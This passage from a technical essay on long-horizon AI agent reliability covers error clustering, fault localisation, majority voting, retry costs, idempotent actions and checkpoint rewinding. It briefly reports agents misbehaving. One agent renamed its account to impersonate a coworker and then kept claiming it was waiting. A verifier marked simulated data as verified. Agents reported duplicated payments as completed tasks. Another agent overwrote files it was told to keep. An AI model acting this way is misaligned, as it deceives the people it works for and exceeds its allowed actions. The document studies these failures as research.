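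Mistakes also came in clusters. In terminal work, 5.3% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 58.1% of steps that followed a wrong one. For software tasks, the figures were 3.0% and 40.4%. If the chance of a mistake in terminal work depended only on whether the previous step was wrong, about 11% of steps would be wrong in the long run, and about 34% of 20-step runs would have no mistakes. With the same share of wrong steps but independent mistakes, only about 10% of runs would have none. Clustering therefore puts the mistakes into fewer runs, which fits the split between good and derailed runs that *The Horizon Gap* describes. But the terminal data mix easy and hard tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the increase after a wrong step.

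Feedback from the environment also seems to matter. Software agents overlooked 76% of their mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time, while terminal agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since a failing test can expose an error the agent missed and a passing test can confirm the repair. This supports checking each step with code where possible, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

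A check at the end of a run may miss the cause of a failure. In 84% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step was correct when judged by itself. About 43% of failed runs had no single turning point, because several weak decisions had gradually led to the failure.

### Finding the mistake and repairing it

Rahman and colleagues asked six frontier models to read complete runs and find the first mistake. The best result was 26.8% on software tasks and 32.3% on terminal tasks. The models often came close. GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 21.9% of the failed software runs and came within three steps in 48.7%. But a retry loop that is off by three steps can end up redoing a chart when the mistake was in the data import.

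The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Scout, on the human labels, and report that it located mistakes better than the frontier models. They also used Scout to choose among several finished runs of the same task, which raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%. The gains were smaller on the software benchmark (75.6% to 78.0%) and the biology benchmark (50.1% to 53.2%).

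In these tests, Scout scored each run by how likely it was to be correct, and the harness kept the run with the highest score. No agent went back to repair the step that Scout had identified. The paper's title therefore suggests more than the experiment shows, which is that a trained judge can pick a better run from several. It is still unclear whether an agent can make good use of knowing where a mistake is.

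Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked more closely at what happens between a fault and its visible effect. The Villanova University researchers studied 95 failed runs from systems in which several agents work together, including some in which the harness wrote the final answer. A language model, Claude, did all the annotation from a written protocol, and the researchers did not measure its agreement with human annotators on the same protocol. But 88 of the runs already had a human label for the decisive mistake. Claude placed the origin of the failure within one step of that label in 59% of them, earlier in 37 runs and later in 11. (The first figure overlaps with the other two.)

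The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the failure became visible was 67% of the run. In a 20-step plan, that would put the fault at about step 4 and the visible failure about 13 steps later. Retrying the step where the failure appears would then not fix the cause.

The agents often had the information they needed to catch the error. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven of those runs. In one run, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

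An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and the system responded in 34, usually by retrying or replanning. Only four of these responses removed part of the faulty state, and none removed all of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the same loop returned in another form.

This result comes from a sample that contains only failed runs. If a response had removed the fault, the run would often have succeeded and been left out of the sample. The study can therefore show what replanning looked like when it didn't work, but not how often it works.

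Claude also judged what might have prevented each failure. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it. An independent judge that read the ignored evidence could have caught 74% of the failures. These are estimates from reading the records, and the researchers did not rerun any agent with the extra controls.

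Some errors also have consequences outside the agent's own state. Wang and colleagues describe a run from another benchmark in which an agent had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where a software repository was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account's name back.

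### A plan that fails although its steps pass

In these cases, a person or a model could point to a wrong action. In the question about Sebastian Cabot from *VReAct*, the main fault is in how the plan connects its parts. The agent had to name the son of John Cabot, who explored the east coast of Ignacio Esparza's native continent for England. The accepted plan had these four subtasks:

| Subtask | Result | What a retry would face |
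|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the region where Esparza was born | Guadalajara, Mexico | Nothing to correct |
| 2. Find the navigator father of the person whose name is associated with that region | Giovanni Battista Caviglia | An instruction that mentions neither the continent nor England |
| 3. Find who explored the east coast of the region in result 2 | James Cook | A person where the instruction expects a region |
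| 4. Find the navigator whose name is result 3 | No answer | The name James Cook |

The first three results passed their checks. The fourth subtask never produced an answer, so there was no final answer to check. The agent kept searching until its budget ran out.

Retrying the fourth subtask cannot help, because it still receives the name James Cook and its instruction is not to find a son. Even the best attempt would only find information about James Cook, so the chance of answering the original question is zero however many attempts are allowed. Retrying the third subtask cannot help either, because it searches for the east coast of a person, which does not exist. Retrying the second might return a different name, but its instruction no longer contains the details that identify Cabot.

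The missing check, which *VReAct* calls an integration check, tests how the results fit together. It verifies whether each reference points to something that exists, whether one result has the type the next subtask needs, and whether the parts are about the entities assumed in the plan. Here, comparing types alone would have stopped the plan before the search for James Cook began.

The step the harness returns to after the rejection is just as important. If it sends the error back to the third subtask, the agent is stuck with the same input. In the *VReAct* design, the harness returns to the planner, which writes a new plan and discards only the results that depended on the faulty connection. The agent could then keep Guadalajara and look for the continent next, although the new plan might also be wrong.

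The *VReAct* pilot did not include an integration check, so this remains a proposal. No version of the system answered the Cabot question in any run. Overall, only one of the 12 runs that carried out a plan gave a correct answer, compared with 12 of the 15 that treated the question as a single task. But the pilot used only five questions, and missing checks were not the only problem. Dividing the usual budget of 12 actions among four subtasks left three for each, so an agent that searched for the wrong thing had almost no actions left to try again.

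Software projects often already have this kind of check, a test suite for the whole program. *VReAct* gives a hypothetical example in which timestamps lose their time zone. The plan changes one file that writes timestamps and another that reads them, and each change passes its own tests. The full suite then fails in three places because other code still uses the old format. Retrying either change would not help, since each does what the plan specified. The planner has to revise the format that the two files share.

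For the business report, a program could compare every growth rate in the text and slides with the workbook after the agent has updated them all. If only the slides are wrong, the agent can redo that step. If every copy matches but the workbook wrongly compares March with February, the harness has to redo the calculation and every step that used it. Finding this second fault requires comparing the workbook with the original request, because the figures all agree with one another.

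## Voting in place of a check

Instead of checking a step, a harness can have the model do it several times and keep the most common answer. If four attempts give growth of 20% and one gives 8%, the harness keeps 20%, and nobody has to write a rule about which months to compare. Agreement between separate attempts is better evidence than agreement between copies of a figure, which may all come from one wrong calculation.

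Voting compares results with one another instead of checking each against a criterion, so it can work where nobody can state the criterion. But the winner is only the answer the model gives most often. If the instruction doesn't mention last year and the model usually picks February, 8% will win the vote, and more votes will make that outcome more certain.

### MAKER and the million moves

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting to get a language model through the Towers of Hanoi. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third, by moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and the researchers counted a single wrong move as failure.

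Their system, MAKER, uses a separate model call for each move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a complete strategy. The model should move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move was of a different disk. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. The reply gives the next move and the resulting position, which the harness passes to the next call. No call includes the earlier history, so the model can't imitate its old mistakes as it did in the addition task of Sinha and colleagues.

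For every move, the harness collects replies until one answer leads every other answer by a set margin. Replies count as the same answer only if the move and the position both match exactly. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) calls this "stochastic redundancy" and contrasts it with sound local certification, which the paper studies.

### How large the margin has to be

Let m be the margin and p the chance that one reply is right, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong replies give the same wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer m ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer m ahead. The original has m more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p / (1 − p))ᵐ times as likely as its mirror image. Those are the odds that the right answer wins. With r = (1 − p) / p, one step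 succeeds with probability 1 / (1 + rᵐ), and a plan of n steps succeeds with probability

(1 + rᵐ)⁻ⁿ.

To finish the plan with probability T, the margin must be at least

ln(T^(−1/n) − 1) / ln r.

For the earlier plan of 20 steps with p = 0.8 and a target of 95%, r is 0.25. The numerator is ln 0.00257 = −5.96 and the denominator is −1.39. Their ratio is 4.3, so the margin has to be 5.

| Margin | Chance that a step ends right | Chance that the plan ends right | Average votes per step |
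|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.2% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 30% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 73% | 4.8 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 92% | 6.6 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 98% | 8.3 |

A perfect check gave the same plan a 97% chance of success with only 1.25 attempts per step, so voting is an inefficient substitute for a good check, but it can beat a poor one. The check that accepted a fifth of wrong results could get at most 36% of plans right throughout, and voting with a margin of three doubles that, as long as the attempts fail independently.

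Longer plans need little extra margin. At p = 0.8 and the same 95% target, 200 steps need a margin of 6 and a million steps need 13. The margin grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, n, so the total number of calls grows in proportion to n ln n. But when each call covers several moves, the whole sequence has to match to count as agreement, and the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

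### The run itself

The researchers first measured how often each model got a single move wrong, and used the formula to choose a margin and project the bill for a 95% chance of success. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* lists ten configurations, including these:

| Model | Error rate per step | Margin needed | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
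| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.58% | 6 | $1,700 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.39% | 12 | $71,200 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35.71% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | none is enough | – |

gpt-oss-20B was the cheapest option, even though its error rate was 16 times that of GPT-4.1 mini. Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini because its provider's service was more reliable. Without voting, GPT-4.1 mini would make its first mistake after about 450 moves on average. By the formula, its chance of finishing all 20 disks without an error is 0.6% with a margin of 2 and 99% with a margin of 3.

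With a margin of 3, MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. This was one run, so it can't confirm the 99%, but the votes converged as the theory predicts. After the third round, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, though one step needed 18 votes.

### Discarding a reply or explaining what was wrong with it

MAKER discards any reply that runs past 750 tokens or breaks the required format, then asks again with the same prompt. It votes only on the replies that pass. The format test also rejects a position that doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once, so MAKER does do some checking, but it doesn't test whether the move is legal.

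In early trials, the researchers had instead used a program to repair common formatting errors and recover the intended answer. They came to suspect that a malformed reply was a sign of confused reasoning. In one such case, the model treated disk 2 as movable although disk 1 was on top of it. It listed three legal moves when there should have been only one under the strategy, and repeated the same reasoning until it hit the token limit.

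The data support them. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones. Long replies were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it did more to reduce shared errors. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both be wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. This happened much more often when long replies were allowed and the repair program was in use, and discarding long replies made it less frequent.

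If the model read an error log from the first attempt before making a second, the two attempts would no longer be independent, and the formula for the margin wouldn't apply. Discarding the failed attempt keeps them independent and leaves nothing in the context for the model to copy. But it also discards whatever the failure revealed, which is a loss if the model lacks a fact that the log could supply. MAKER's experiments did not include a log, so they can't show which method is better.

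Discarding malformed replies also assumes that the model usually gets the format right. In *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters failed to produce any readable operation in 51 of 88 cases. Drawing again from the same prompt would mostly have produced more unreadable replies. When the surrounding program chose what to act on and which operation to use, the malformed replies disappeared. A well-designed harness might therefore redraw once or twice, then state the format rule more clearly or ask the model to do less.

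A stricter test before the vote can help more than a format filter. In *From Discovery to Decision*, Li and Li (2026) had a model sort lists of words and discarded every reply that didn't contain exactly the words in the original list. (Melliar-Smith's acceptance test for sorting left out this comparison.) On 384 lists, the filter raised the vote's accuracy from 74.2% to 92.2%. It corrected 69 answers and made no correct answer wrong, because correct answers always pass the test.

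### When the attempts share an error

The vote came close to failing on the step that took 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and one peg ran from 14 down to 2. Some replies misidentified 14 as the top disk and made the same illegal move, placing disk 13 on that peg. But they wrote the resulting position in two different ways, so the harness counted them as two candidates, and neither got as many votes as the right answer.

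Splitting the wrong votes among different answers can help the right answer win. Li and Li prove that merging wrong answers into one can never improve a vote's accuracy. In their example, each reply is right 30% of the time, wrong 60% of the time and gives no answer 10% of the time. A plurality vote over 16 replies is right 7.4% of the time if all the wrong replies agree, and 88.7% of the time if they are spread evenly over 32 answers.

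Voters can also make errors together in some cases. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models this with a shared failure that changes the error rate of all nine voters at once. If each voter is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in about 0.09% of cases. Suppose instead that the voters still average 10%, but in one case in 20 something misleads them all, and each is then wrong 90% of the time. The majority is then wrong in 5% of cases, and adding voters won't help.

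Meyerson and colleagues looked for such steps in advance. They ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 random moves, and it got no move wrong both times. At its measured error rate, each run would contain about 22 errors, so if only a fixed set of hard moves caused errors, some moves would have been wrong in both runs. But this test could easily miss a few bad steps in a million, and one is enough to ruin the run. They acknowledged that a few steps had much higher error rates for no apparent reason.

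*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports a puzzle in which such steps are common. In Checkers Jumping, red and blue pieces in a single row have to swap sides by sliding and jumping. The prompt again supplied the best strategy, and the harness again chose each move by a vote with a margin of three. The solutions are short, at 143 moves for 11 pieces a side and 195 for 13. Even so, o4-mini with voting solved only 76% of the runs with 11 pieces a side, 16% with 12 and none with 13.

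The failures came from a few specific moves, not from the length of the task. Most moves were almost never wrong, but on a few of them o4-mini was wrong more than half the time, usually because it dropped a piece when it copied out a long row of the same colour. With GPT-5.2, voting solved nearly every run at 14 and 16 pieces and none at 15. On steps like these, a larger margin makes the right answer less likely to win. If the right answer has a 45% chance against a single rival, it wins 35% of the time with a margin of 3 and only 12% with a margin of 10. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) proves the general rule that, as independent votes accumulate, the right answer is almost certain to win if it is likelier than every rival and to lose if any rival is likelier.

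Pushkin and Abbé doubt that MAKER's filter would catch an error the model makes confidently, though they did not test it. They agree that voting suits the Towers of Hanoi, since o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time on any move with up to 12 disks.

The paper's own method, LEAD, accepts a move if the model's first replies all agree. Otherwise, it has the model predict eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, then uses these longer predictions to vote on the disputed move. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when it started at that move, but every time when it started two moves earlier. With 13 pieces, LEAD raised o4-mini's success rate from zero to 76% but used nearly five times as many tokens.

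Another remedy is to vary the prompt, which Meyerson and colleagues suggested for steps that keep failing. When Li and Li shuffled the words in the prompt differently for each call, the accuracy of the vote rose by 21.1 percentage points, although single replies were no more accurate than before.

Using different models may also help, since Pushkin and Abbé found that each model had trouble with largely different moves. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) likewise treats whether the models' errors are independent as the deciding factor. But different models can still make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

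Turning reasoning on doesn't remove the problem either. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. But the models also got fewer problems wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

### Trying this on ordinary work

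Towers of Hanoi suits voting unusually well, and a program could solve it outright. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they use the puzzle to test whether a model can carry out a very long series of steps, not to find the solution. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), Cognizant's own account of the work, describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan" and leaves planning for later.

An agent that updates a business report has to write its own plan, and voting on each step can't fix a plan that leaves something out. Meyerson and colleagues began to address this by having agents propose ways to split up a multiplication problem and vote on the proposals. Their system solved every five-digit problem and about 95% of the six-digit ones. But multiplication, unlike a business report, has one right answer and well-known ways to divide the work.

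Office work does include small steps with short answers, such as calculating a growth rate, and five attempts at one are easy to compare. But five versions of a paragraph will all differ, and so will five correct programs. *RTLC* (2026) points out that majority voting is well defined only when the possible outputs form a small set of labels. In *DIANOIA* (2026), voting over five samples added just two percentage points on MBPP, a set of programming problems. A harness could instead run the programs and compare their outputs, but it would need suitable inputs to run them on.

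Every call in MAKER also starts from a short and complete description of the position. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, tested an office task that is fairly close to this, which was to work out the sales tax on 40 invented cross-border transactions. The task has five known subtasks, such as finding the right country and looking up the rate. Santos varied how many agents shared the work and did not use voting. One agent got 72% of the cases right, five narrow agents got 77%, and the two arrangements in between got 83%, so the finest division was not clearly the best. When Santos inserted one false record in the correct format, accuracy fell in every arrangement, and it fell most where the work was most divided. A format filter would let such a record through, and repeated votes on the next subtask would all start from it.

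Coding agents don't meet the condition of independent errors well. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) reports that a majority of the agents failed in 23 of 55 cases and treats this as evidence against independence. Before relying on a vote, a developer can repeat the test that Meyerson and colleagues ran, by having the model do a sample of steps twice and counting how often both attempts are wrong. The developer must know the right answers for that sample, so even a system that votes needs a way to check correctness at least once.

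## What repeated attempts cost

The case for retrying assumes that more attempts are affordable and harmless. How many attempts a step needs depends on how often the check accepts one, right or wrong, and the earlier formulas gave this chance as s = pt + (1 − p)a. The harness makes attempt k only if the check rejected all k − 1 attempts before it, which has probability (1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹. Adding these probabilities up to attempt K gives the expected number of attempts per step:

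(1 − (1 − s)ᴷ) / s.

With p = 0.8, t = 0.95, a = 0.2 and K = 3, s is 0.8 and the average is 1.24 attempts. A perfect check gives the same figure, because the right results that this check rejects (4% of attempts) happen to balance the wrong ones that it accepts. A hard step with p = 0.3 is much more expensive:

| Step | Average attempts | Right result accepted | Wrong result accepted | All three attempts rejected |
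|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.8 | 1.24 | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| p = 0.3 | 1.91 | 54% | 27% | 19% |

Dividing the average number of attempts by the chance of ending with a right result gives 1/(pt), which is 1.3 attempts per right result for the first step and 3.5 for the hard one. The limit K cancels out, so raising it doesn't change the average compute used per right result if every attempt uses the same amount and is equally likely to succeed. In practice, later attempts often use more compute and succeed less often.

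Each attempt also has to be checked. A gate adds almost nothing to the cost. If a judge costs half as much as an attempt, the average cost of the first step rises from 1.24 to 1.86 times that of a single unchecked attempt (1.24 × 1.5).

### Why token use grows faster than attempts

An agent usually makes several model calls in one attempt, and many harnesses resend the whole history with each call. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) derives that if each call adds d tokens, the model reads about d × n(n + 1)/2 tokens over n calls. Doubling the number of calls therefore roughly quadruples the tokens read.

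Suppose a step starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions, an attempt takes five calls, and each call adds 1,000 tokens. The harness can keep the failed attempts in the context, or clear them and pass on a 500-token error log for each:

| Attempt | Tokens read if the history stays | Tokens read with only the logs |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Second | 45,000 | 22,500 |
| Third | 70,000 | 25,000 |
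| All three | 135,000 | 67,500 |

With the full history, three attempts use almost seven times as many tokens as one. Most steps don't need three attempts, so the average is lower. On average, a step with p = 0.8 uses 1.6 times as many tokens as a single attempt, and the hard step uses 3.5 times as many.

If the harness keeps one history for the whole plan, a failed attempt keeps adding tokens after the step has passed, because every later call rereads it. For a 20-step plan that takes 100 calls, the calls read 5.15 million tokens in total. A single failed attempt increases the number of calls by 5% but the number of tokens by 10%.

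Model providers reduce this cost by caching text that the model has already processed and charging much less to reread it. Even so, Bai, Huang and colleagues found in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) that rereading cached text was the largest expense in every phase of a coding agent's work with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The discount applies only while the beginning of the text stays the same. According to *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), applications that keep rearranging or replacing their context can reuse 1% of it or less. A harness that clears a failed attempt should therefore cut it off the end of the history and leave the earlier text unchanged.

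### A few steps can take most of the budget

An average of 1.24 attempts doesn't reliably predict how many tokens a single run will use. Suppose 19 steps of a plan pass on the first attempt, one can never pass, and each step starts with a clean context. With the token counts above, the 19 passing steps use 380,000 tokens. The failing step uses 135,000 tokens at K = 3, about a quarter of the total, and 1.3 million at K = 10, or 78%.

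Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times each on 500 real software bugs. The run that used the most tokens on a bug typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, but the difference could reach 30-fold. Accuracy rose slightly from the run with the fewest tokens to the run with the second fewest, then levelled off. The runs that used many tokens repeatedly viewed and edited the same files.

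There were 230 bugs that every model solved and 100 that none did. The models generally used more tokens on the bugs they couldn't solve, with GPT-5 using less than half a million more and Kimi K2 about two million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models had no reliable way to recognise a hopeless task. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) likewise reports that coding agents made several failed repairs before giving up. An attempt limit is useful here because it stops further token use even if the model would have carried on.

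The models were also bad at predicting their own token use. Their predictions were consistently too low and had a correlation of at most 0.39 with the actual figures. A harness can instead track token use as the run proceeds, and *TokenCast* (2026) presents a way to keep updating the forecast without more model calls.

Retries also take time. Repairs have to run one after another because each needs the previous error log, whereas independent attempts can run at once. Parallel work still has to wait for its slowest part. If the 20 steps were independent and ran in parallel, each would need 1.24 attempts on average, but at least one step would need a third attempt in 56% of plans, and the whole plan would take about 2.5 rounds on average.

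### ChromaFlow: more recovery, no visible gain

Mittal (2026), in *ChromaFlow*, tested whether extra planning and recovery improved a working agent. ChromaFlow has a planner that chooses among tools such as web search, document readers and Python, and a reliability layer that handles timeouts and limits tool calls. Mittal ran a fixed baseline and an expanded version on the same 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level, and later tried a third version with stricter controls:

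| | Baseline | Expanded recovery | Stricter controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29 | 27 | 30 |
| Attempts at questions | 57 | 58 | 59 |
| Total time | 111 minutes | 121 minutes | 91 minutes |
| Estimated cost | $197 | $232 | $186 |
| Error traces in the logs | 62 | 141 | not given |
| Mentions of tool failures | 170 | 282 | not given |

The expanded version corrected four of the baseline's wrong answers but got six wrong that the baseline had right. If the changes had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 75% of the time, so the result doesn't establish that extra recovery lowers accuracy. But the expanded version cost 17% more and produced over twice as many error traces, with no visible benefit.

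Mittal warns against retrying errors that repetition can't fix, such as a missing file or an unavailable service. The experiment did not test the added parts separately, so it can't show how much of the extra cost came from such retries. The number of attempts at whole questions barely changed, which suggests most of the extra work happened within attempts.

The third version used a single search provider and switched off several automatic adjustments. Mittal describes it as substantially more expensive, but according to the published estimates it cost less than both earlier versions. It beat the baseline by one question, which could easily be luck.

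*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) found that token use rose across 35 successive releases of a coding agent's harness, while the share of tasks solved stayed flat. The AWS guide *Agent monitoring, management and recovery* recommends progressively longer pauses between retries and a fixed retry budget.

### When a check earns its cost

A check is worth running if the loss it prevents exceeds the cost it adds. Let p be the probability that an attempt is correct, c the cost of an attempt, v the cost of a check, L the loss from passing on a wrong result, and F the cost of the fallback. Without a check, the step costs c + (1 − p)L on average.

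With a check, let E be the expected number of attempts. The harness pays for E attempts and E verdicts. It still passes on a wrong result with probability E(1 − p)a, and it reaches the fallback with probability (1 − s)ᴷ. The check therefore earns its cost if

(1 − p)(1 − Ea)L > E(c + v) − c + (1 − s)ᴷF.

For the step with p = 0.8 and E = 1.24, the left side is 0.15L. If each attempt costs 10 cents, each judge call costs 5 cents, and the fallback is a person whose time costs $5, the right side averages 12.6 cents, with 8.6 cents for the extra attempts and the judge and 4 cents for the occasional fallback. The check saves money if a wrong result would cost more than about 84 cents, as a false growth rate in a manager's report almost certainly would.

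If p rises to 0.99 and nothing else changes, the threshold rises to about $7.60 because the judge has few mistakes to catch. A free gate with the same t and a would have a threshold of about 90 cents. So as models improve, expensive judges become harder to justify on routine steps, while cheap gates remain worthwhile.

The loss also depends on where the step is in the plan. If a final check would catch the mistake, L is only the cost of redoing the work. At 10 cents a step, a mistake in step 5 of 20 means repeating 16 steps for $1.60, so the judge is worth its price at p = 0.8. A mistake in step 18 wastes only 30 cents, which is too little to justify the judge. This assumes that the final check can trace the mistake to its source. Early checks are worth more if it can't, and frontier models usually failed to do this in the study by Rahman and colleagues.

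### One retry budget for the whole plan

A harness can also limit the total number of failures in a plan. Anand, Wang and Du (2026), in *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?*, studied such limits using simple programs instead of language models, which let them calculate the exact chances of success. Each task had eight operations, and for each one the program had to find the one correct option among four or eight. The run ended once the program's total errors across all the operations exceeded a set limit.

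One program guessed at random but ruled out options that had failed. With an allowance of eight errors, or one per operation, it completed only 6.5% of the tasks, so most of its retries were in runs that failed. With b options, it makes (b − 1)/2 wrong guesses per operation on average, which comes to 12 errors per task with four options and 28 with eight.

When allowed 56 errors, the program completed every task. It needed about 28 calls on average, compared with eight for a program that always knew the right option. A program that didn't remember its failed guesses completed only 79% of the tasks with the same limit. Language models don't guess at random, but they also waste part of a shared budget if they repeat failed choices.

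### Repeating an action that may already have worked

In those experiments, a wrong guess left the task's state unchanged, but real services don't guarantee that. Suppose an agent asks a payment service to charge a customer and the connection times out. The request may never have arrived, or the service may have charged the customer and lost the reply. The agent sees the same error either way, so it risks charging the customer twice if it retries and not at all if it gives up.

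Retrying is safe if the action is idempotent. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* explains that a client can call an idempotent operation any number of times and its side effects will occur only once. Typing 20% into a given cell is idempotent, while adding a row, charging a card or emailing a manager is not. A service can make these actions safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a label that identifies the request. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the first result and does nothing more.

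When a language model retries a request, it may change the wording or the reference number, whereas ordinary software can resend the same request exactly. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *ACRFence* that an agent made a duplicate payment in all ten trials when it was returned to a checkpoint before the payment. The harness should therefore create the reference number instead of the model, and store it where a restart can't erase it.

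In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the key comes from chosen fields of the request. An invoice number would be a good choice, because it stays the same when the model rewords the message. Services also have different rules for keys. Stripe, the payments company, returns an error if a request reuses a key with different details. It may also delete keys after 24 hours, after which reusing a key starts a new request. If Stripe has stored an error for a request, repeating that request returns the same error, according to its *Advanced error handling*. An agent should therefore keep the key when it retries after a timeout and use a new one when it corrects the request.

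If the service doesn't accept keys, the agent has to check the current state before it repeats an action. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) puts this rule into a layer around the tools. After an unclear reply, a verifier reads the state and returns true if the action worked, false if it didn't, or unknown. The layer stops on true, repeats the action on false, and waits and checks again on unknown. The verifier has to test the entire intended effect because, for example, an invoice record may exist but lack the amount.

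In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how well inspection prevents duplicate actions. Nine models used simulated services for payments, email and other office tasks, and a ledger recorded every effect. If an action had taken effect but the reply was lost, the six frontier models duplicated it in 0.5% of cases, because they almost always checked before retrying. If the request was still in progress and took effect 90 seconds later, they duplicated the action in 56% of cases. Typically, an agent checked, found nothing and sent the request again.

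Li proves that inspection alone can't solve this problem without a known limit on how long a request may stay in progress. One request may never take effect, and another may take effect long after the agent has stopped waiting. Until the second one takes effect, the agent can't tell them apart. It must repeat the action to finish the task in the first case, so it will also repeat it in the second, where the action will then happen twice.

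Waiting helps avoid duplicates, but it can be slow. When Li used delays of between 40 seconds and two hours, a harness with an assumed limit of one hour completed 84% of tasks with no duplicates and took 50 minutes on average. When every service accepted keys and the harness attached them, it completed 94% of tasks in an average of 1.5 minutes. In the late-request tests with keys, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate.

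A harness can also cause duplicates by retrying without telling the model. These automatic retries reduced the share of tasks completed with no duplicates from 72% to 50%. *Agent libOS* (2026) blocks automatic repetition after an unclear outcome until it has enough evidence of what happened. The agent's final report is little help in finding duplicates afterwards, because the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate.

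### Rewinding to an earlier checkpoint

Changes to files are easier to undo than payments. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves an agent's context and workspace files each time the agent calls the model. If the agent decides it is stuck, it can choose an earlier checkpoint and write a note about what it has learned. The system then restores that checkpoint and adds the note.

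Zhuang and colleagues tested it on 82 engineering tasks with five to 12 requirements each. After a failed submission, the agent learned the first requirement it had missed. A run ended when five submissions in a row failed on the same requirement. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed:

| Method | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2 | 33.7 |
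| Continue, with a safety check before every action | 34.1 | 36.2 |
| Restart from the beginning with a record of past failures | 78.0 | 43.1 |
| AgentRewind | 87.8 | 51.2 |

One task was to repair a library for astronomical images while leaving six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. An agent used the wrong setting, overwrote the files, and couldn't recreate them. Restarting restored the files but discarded the finished repairs, and none of 26 restarts met every requirement. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake but went back to just before it and kept the repairs.

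Restoring the files made the biggest difference. When the researchers restored only the context, GPT-5.4's success rate fell to 43.9%, well below its score with no rewinding. Without the note, the success rate was 51.2%.

The safety check nearly halved GPT-5.4's score. A small model reviewed every action and could block it, so one likely cause is that the check blocked legitimate actions. GPT-5.4 mini did about as well with the check as without it.

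On Terminal-Bench 2.0, AgentRewind's lead over continuing was smaller. Agents completed 83.1% of tasks with AgentRewind and 78.7% by continuing, a difference of about four tasks. Zhuang and colleagues set no limit on tokens and did not report costs, so it is unclear whether rewinding would still do better on an equal budget. But AgentRewind did help agents that were already stuck. Starting from the same 50 failed runs, agents with AgentRewind completed 30%, compared with 8% for agents that continued.

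AgentRewind can't undo network requests, calls to outside services or changes in programs outside the workspace. If an agent emails the business report and then rewinds to an earlier step, the manager still has the email, but the restored context has no record of it unless the agent mentioned it in its note. A harness that allows rewinding therefore needs a separate log of outside actions that rewinding doesn't erase. Where possible, the plan should also have the agent send the email only after every check that could trigger a rewind has passed.

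## What a system can do when attempts run out

A limit of three attempts rarely stops an agent at any given step, but it will often stop it somewhere in a long run. If the check accepts each attempt with probability s, a step exhausts its K attempts with probability (1 − s)ᴷ. The chance that a run of n steps contains at least one exhausted step is

1 − (1 − (1 − s)ᴷ)ⁿ.

The table applies this to s = 0.8 with limits of two, three and four attempts, all of which are defaults in popular frameworks for building agents:

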